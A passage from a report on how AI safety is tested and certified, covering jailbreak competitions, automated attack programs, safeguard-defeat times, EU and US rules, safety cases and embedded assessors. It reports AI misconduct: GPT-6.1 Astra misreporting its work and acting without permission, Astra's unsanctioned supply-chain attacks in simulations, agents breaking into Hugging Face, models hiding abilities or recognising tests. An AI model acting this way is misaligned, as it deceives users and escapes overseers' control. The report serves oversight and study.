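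More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Participants could make several attempts in one session, so the organisers also calculated the success rate by session, which was 12.7%. But participants got every model to break the rules repeatedly in every kind of behaviour they targeted, so the rate by behaviour was 100%. That rate is the most relevant for an attacker who wants a particular result and can keep trying.

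Indirect attacks, in which the harmful instruction came from material the agent read, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. A jailbreak test that covers only what users type would have missed the more successful kind of attack.

The judging may have inflated the totals a little. An automated judge made the first decision, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had a good reason to appeal if the judge wrongly rejected their attack, but no reason to report an attack it wrongly accepted. The organisers applied a stricter automated judge before they reused any of the attacks.

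They then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a new test set and ran it on 19 models. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. One reusable wording succeeded for 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

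A fixed attack set can therefore be a demanding test if it comes from people who were adapting their attacks to current models. The test will get easier as developers learn to block those attacks, so the organisers planned to keep the ranking private and add new attacks from later competitions. Their results are for models from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better or worse.

Competitions make it harder to compare models fairly. OpenAI's o3 was added late, after participants had spent weeks practising on the other models, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. A fixed set avoids this problem because every model faces the same attacks.

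### Forecasting rare failures

A developer may run only 1,000 tests before releasing a model that will receive millions of requests. In 2025, Jones and colleagues studied how to forecast rare failures from a small number of tests. One way is to measure how likely the model was to fail on each test, instead of just counting the failures.

Suppose the testers can calculate, for each request, the chance that the model will give a harmful answer, for example from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Among the first 10 requests, the highest chance is one in a million. Among 100 requests it is one in 100,000, and among 1,000 it is one in 10,000. If the testers sent each of the 1,000 requests once, they would probably see no failures. But the highest chance has grown tenfold each time the number of requests did. If this continues, the worst of a million requests will have about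 a one-in-ten chance of producing a harmful answer.

This forecast is far more informative than the 3/*n* rule, which would show only that the average failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A developer could also use it to anticipate a problem that would first appear weeks after release. But the forecast assumes that the trend continues to a thousand times as many requests as anyone tested, and it may not.

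The forecast also assumes that future requests come from the same source as the tests, which is not true of an attacker's requests. Testers could apply the forecasting method to an automated attacker's attempts. The forecast would then cover the same attacker with more time, but not someone who finds a better way to attack.

### Putting an adaptive attacker in the script

A certification body could try to combine the two approaches by specifying an attack program and a budget, then letting the program adapt its attacks to each product. Every product would face the same attacker, which would preserve some of the comparability that makes scripts useful.

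Automated attackers are already strong enough to be worth including. They defeated most of the twelve defences, and in February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates jailbreaks against what AISI described as the best-defended systems. OpenAI says that before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it tested the model with its latest internal attack programs and reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

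Such programs can require a lot of computing. One well-known method uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of just 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues consider attacks of this kind unreliable and generally recommend others. A certification body would have to decide how much computing to pay for, and a product that withstood an attack run with little computing might fail against one run with more.

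A standard attack program also has some of the weaknesses of a fixed list. Once developers know which program they will face, they can train their models to resist it without making them much safer against other attackers. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their attacks as a target in this way. In the same study, human attackers also found attacks that the automated search missed. In another study that Talluri summarises, an AI agent asked to break published defences succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real implementations. Those results are from 2025, and agents have improved since, but a certification body that relied on a program alone would need evidence that the program now matches skilled people.

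### What it costs to defeat safeguards

Defences look better when measured by the effort a successful attack takes than by attack success rates, which can make them seem to have achieved very little.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak is a method that works for a wide range of harmful requests. But some systems took much longer to break than others. AISI compared two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. On requests about biological misuse, an expert needed about 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

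This difference of about 40 times is based on only one successful search for each system. Suppose, as a rough model, that the expert is equally likely to find a working attack in any minute. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The exact factor is much less certain, because under the same model a single seven-hour search is compatible with an average search time anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours.

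The time also depends on the testers' access and skill. OpenAI has given AISI's team access to unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some protections during the tests so that the team could examine others separately. An equally skilled attacker without this access would normally need longer. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one that took its expert seven hours.

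Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users of an open-weight model can remove its training to refuse and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

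Buyers also cannot assume that the most capable model is the best defended. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from the Gray Swan competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter much more.

Seven hours is less than a working day for one expert, so it would not deter a well-funded group. If the expert publishes the method, a novice may be able to copy it in minutes. A company that hosts its own model can reduce this risk by looking for new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

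A defence that some experts can defeat may still be adequate for its purpose. A filter that stops well-known jailbreaks will prevent many attempts by curious teenagers or careless criminals, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against such attackers. A developer who claims that a defence is adequate against them can test this by giving novices a set amount of time to break it and counting how many succeed. The grader would have to check whether the answers the novices got from the model were correct and usable, because a jailbroken model can comply with a dangerous request and still get the details wrong.

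Delaying attackers can also be valuable. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models create a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but it is not yet cheap or widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare. Even breakable safeguards can provide this period, although it ends sooner if someone releases an equally capable model without them.

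### Comparing one version with the next

Fixed attack sets are most useful for comparing versions of a model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. A contest between human attackers would make the change harder to measure cleanly, because the attackers would learn from the first model before they tried the second.

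These are OpenAI's own figures for its own product, and they may overstate how much Astra improved against attacks in general if OpenAI trained it on attacks similar to those in the set. The 8.5% is also not an attacker's chance of success. An attacker would look for more requests like the ones Astra failed to refuse, which raises the risk. But OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts for misuse, which lowers it.

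Two sets of tests can also lead to opposite conclusions about which version of a model is safer. In OpenAI's own evaluations, Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its assigned scope. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target depends on, more often than previous OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, since the two organisations gave the models different tasks, but a buyer who had seen only one would have misjudged how the model had changed.

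## What approval of an AI system now rests on

An outside laboratory has to test a voting system before the EAC certifies it. A company generally needs no outside approval to release a new general-purpose AI model in the United States or the European Union. The company decides for itself whether to release the model, and the law mostly determines what it must test, write down or publish.

### The EU's AI Act

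The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets credit. A provider must show that its system meets these requirements before selling it. In most areas the provider does the assessment itself, by checking its quality controls and technical documents against the Act and then signing a declaration that the system conforms.

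The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, European standards that officially count as a way of meeting the law. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. The notified body examines the documents, can ask for more evidence or run its own tests, and can refuse a certificate. If AI is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do, the assessor for that product also checks the AI.

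The Act comes closest to a claim about attackers in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. It requires measures "where appropriate" against several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Unlike Common Criteria, it does not prescribe an attack test or specify how strong an attacker the system must resist. The Act's general rule on testing requires metrics and thresholds set in advance, which suits a scripted test. A provider that ran a fixed attack set and stayed below its own threshold could plausibly argue that it had complied.

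Harmonised standards were supposed to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the rules apply, a buyer cannot assume that anyone has assessed a high-risk system under Article 15.

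The largest general-purpose models come under separate rules. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model. The developer's own staff may do this testing.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The code also calls for a written explanation of why a model's risks are acceptable and, in many cases, for outside evaluators. The AI Office does not approve models before release, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn.

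### American laws and promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also relies on safety frameworks. Large developers must publish one, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Because the law holds a company to its own promises, a company can lower its risk of being fined by promising less.

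OpenAI (2026) published a single governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit both the California law and the European code. The framework covers released models, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around the company's oversight. Yet several of the failures that led OpenAI to change its practices in 2026 happened before release.

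Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI assessors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. An auditor whose certificate helps protect a client from lawsuits needs to be especially independent, because a lenient certificate would benefit the client and could leave injured people worse off.

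The main commitment at federal level is voluntary. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to "self-police" AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, so a company could ignore a critical audit without breaking the law.

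A court could still stop a developer. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party. If a judge granted the order, it would amount to an approval requirement for that one company.

### What the safety frameworks promise

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

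Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment appeared in the document, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so these scores do not measure how safe the companies' models are. They also took their ideal from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is also a co-author of theirs. Another group might weight the criteria differently.

In the detailed findings, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A test result cannot show that a safeguard keeps risk below a limit the company has not stated. If a company reported that attackers succeeded in 2% of attempts, readers could not tell from its framework whether that was good enough.

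Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. They tended to focus on set categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Policies like these have the same weakness as a fixed test list, which can miss risks that are not on it.

The frameworks left companies free to decide much later what they would do. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks might work better for improving a company's own practices than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

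### How OpenAI decides

In practice, a developer tests a model, chooses safeguards, decides whether to release it, and then reports some of the evidence in a system card. David Robinson led the writing of the GPT-6 Astra card while working at OpenAI. He later resigned and argued that the company was not being nearly careful enough. A system card can contain damaging facts, and thezvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks Astra's did. But the people who write the card work for the company whose decision it explains, and outsiders usually read it only after the company has made that decision.

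Astra's release also shows that a company may release a model despite a dangerous result. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said that Astra might have reached "Critical", a threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework. The company tightened its security and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met the new requirements. In September it confirmed the rating and began releasing the model, limiting the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported. OpenAI was therefore relying on its safeguards rather than on a claim that Astra was incapable of harm.

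Tests before release can also miss faults that appear in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which employees had begun to use on a limited basis. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures seen in use, started monitoring the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access.

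Tests did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that it was scrapping the planned launch, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra appeared. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

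This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could affect a commercial decision. OpenAI planned to train more models from the same base, and in November it described GPT-6.1 Astra as "held back" until the model could meet the company's standards.

The case is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that put other people at risk, because a model that lies about its work and oversteps its instructions is also a bad product. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business. Jain also didn't give a fixed pass mark. She compared the model with its predecessor, and a company that required only that each model be no worse than the last could keep releasing models with the same serious fault.

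### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to train or release.

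In a safety case, the writer must explain why the completed tasks make the system safe, whereas a checklist only records whether each task was completed. The writer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each one. A reviewer can then challenge either the evidence or the step from the smaller claims to the larger one.

Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments that an advanced AI system is safe: the model cannot cause a given harm, controls would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, and the model is unlikely to attempt it. Tests can provide evidence for all three, but a model that hides its abilities during testing would undermine the first, and one that recognises tests could undermine the third. The second can still hold in both cases if the controls do not depend on the model's cooperation.

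Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Anyone can email the agent, so the threat model includes attackers who write messages to trick it. These attackers have no help from the shop's staff and can reach its computers only by email. The shop claims that no attack will cost it more than $20,000.

The first smaller claim, about access, is that the payment system, which the agent cannot change, refuses any refund above $50 and pays no more than 100 refunds in any half-hour. The second, about monitoring, is that an alarm sounds at the 51st refund of the day, which is more than the shop normally pays. The third, about response, is that staff stop all payments within 30 minutes of the alarm.

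If every refund that day were fraudulent, the attacker would get 51 before the alarm and at most 100 more before staff stopped the payments. The loss would be

151 × $50 = $7,550.

A reviewer might then notice that an attacker could take 50 refunds a day without setting off the alarm. The shop would lose $2,500 a day, and the total would reach $20,000 on the eighth day. The shop could respond by comparing every refund with the warehouse's record of returned goods at the end of each week. Seven days of undetected refunds would cost $17,500, which is below the limit.

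But the attacker could combine the two methods. Six quiet days followed by a burst on the seventh would cost $15,000 + $7,550 = $22,550, so the claim is still false. If the shop makes the comparison at the end of every third day, the worst case is two quiet days and a burst, or $12,550. The revised case supports the claim, with some room for error.

The shop should also hire people to attack the agent. If they try for two weeks and never obtain a false refund, that suggests fraud will be less common. The $12,550 stays the same, because the calculation already assumes that the agent approves every fraudulent request, so the shop does not need to know whether a cleverer attacker could fool the agent. But if the testers find a way to make the agent raise its own refund limit, the calculation is no longer valid and the shop has to stop and repair the system.

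Scripted tests are also useful in this case. A tester can ask for a refund of $50.01, or for 101 refunds in half an hour, and check that the payment system refuses. Reviewers should also read the code that enforces these limits, which is far smaller than a language model. Staff need to rehearse the response, because a stop button may not work when they need it. Tom's Hardware mentions an incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

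The approval should end if the shop changes something the argument depends on. Raising the refund limit to $500 would increase the loss from a single burst to $75,500, even if the agent still passed every attack test.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification meets people's needs. The shop's calculation is mostly verification. It shows that the system keeps losses below $20,000, but not that this was the right goal. The agent could stay within the limit and still send one customer's address to another.

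The harms that worry AI developers most are also harder to cap than refunds, since a single answer with usable instructions for a weapon may be enough to cause them. The probability of such a catastrophe can't be calculated by multiplying refunds. Anthropic has written that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, and that a safety case should ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

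### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage in which an advanced model learns by trial and reward. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

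The proposal followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It has three technical parts, much like the shop's case. Developers should train the model to behave as intended, contain it in case it does not, and monitor what it does. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. The proposal does not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

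*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review process. Someone outside the team that wrote the case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer this report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alarm in time.

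The dissenting report is perhaps the most valuable part, because somebody is paid to find the equivalent of the shop's slow attack. The individual veto also helps, because a majority cannot overrule one worried reviewer. But every reviewer with a veto works for OpenAI, and an executive who repeatedly stopped profitable work might be pressured to approve it.

OpenAI said in August that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A model might therefore keep acting for about an hour. A safety case has to show that the model could not do unacceptable damage in that time, which depends on what it can access.

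OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes this into account. OpenAI now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. This unscripted testing of the containment is more useful to the safety case than sending the model many more scripted requests, but it will miss attacks that these models fail to find or deliberately withhold.

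OpenAI has since proposed something similar for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the rule.

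### When the safety case becomes paperwork

A company can write a long safety case without learning anything about its system. Anthropic expects that a full case for an AI model could easily run to hundreds of pages, and a busy executive may read only the conclusion. The people writing it usually know which conclusion the company wants, so they may stop once they have evidence for it.

A safety case has failed even in an industry with far more experience of them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because so many people assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. He thought the exercise had become paperwork.

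OpenAI's critics make a related argument about rules in general. Robinson wrote that people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. The blogger thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that determined people can game any rule, but he still wants laws as well. He also doubts that completing every item in OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Among other things, he would treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it, because otherwise a company could record a long series of blocked escapes as successes.

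The objection that a safety case cannot make a careless company careful is correct, but it is less convincing as a reason to go back to a list of test results. A careless company can produce that list too, and it gives a reviewer less to challenge. A reviewer could find the error in the shop's first safety case with simple arithmetic.

A few mechanical rules can also make empty paperwork harder to pass off as evidence. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a score for AI agents that combines their behaviour, operating context, legal compliance and governance. Suppose an agent scores 95 out of 100 on each of the first three and 20 on governance. An ordinary average would be about 76. Bousetouane multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which gives about 64, so a weak area lowers the result more. Certain serious faults or missing evidence block release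 whatever the score.

Blocking release when evidence is missing is a good rule, and it would have helped with Ciber's reports on voting machines. The score deserves more caution because Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose tool includes the score. A document can also be present but wrong, so somebody still has to read it.

### Who can refuse

An auditor needs independence from the company, access to the evidence, and some power to withhold approval. Present arrangements differ most in how much of that power the auditor has.

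| Arrangement | Who judges | What they can examine | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems, most areas | The provider | Its own records and system | The provider beforehand, authorities afterwards |
| EU biometric systems that need outside assessment | A notified body | Documents and data, with further tests if needed | The notified body |
| Largest models in the EU | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Developer's reports, and more on demand | The developer beforehand, the Commission afterwards |
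| California's frontier AI law | The developer | Public framework and reports | The developer, though the state can seek fines |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | OpenAI's senior leaders | The safety case and the dissenting report | Any one of those leaders, for a training run |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI |

A notified body has the strongest formal position in the table, although the provider chooses and pays it, as voting-system manufacturers do with their test laboratories. The embedded assessors may well know more about AI, but their formal position is weaker. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments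 under the White House accord.

Apollo's assignment resembles a safety case. Its team of six will spend four months assessing four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers. The claims concern whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If one claim fails, the others may still provide some protection, so this assessment is much more informative than a single pass rate.

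OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

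The other assignments are narrower. METR will first examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publicly disclose results for models used only inside the company. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, which thezvi considers close to contract work.

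In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the November agreements fell short of this. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their claim. The assignments are short, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain employees. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, including the rule that any senior reviewer can stop a training run.
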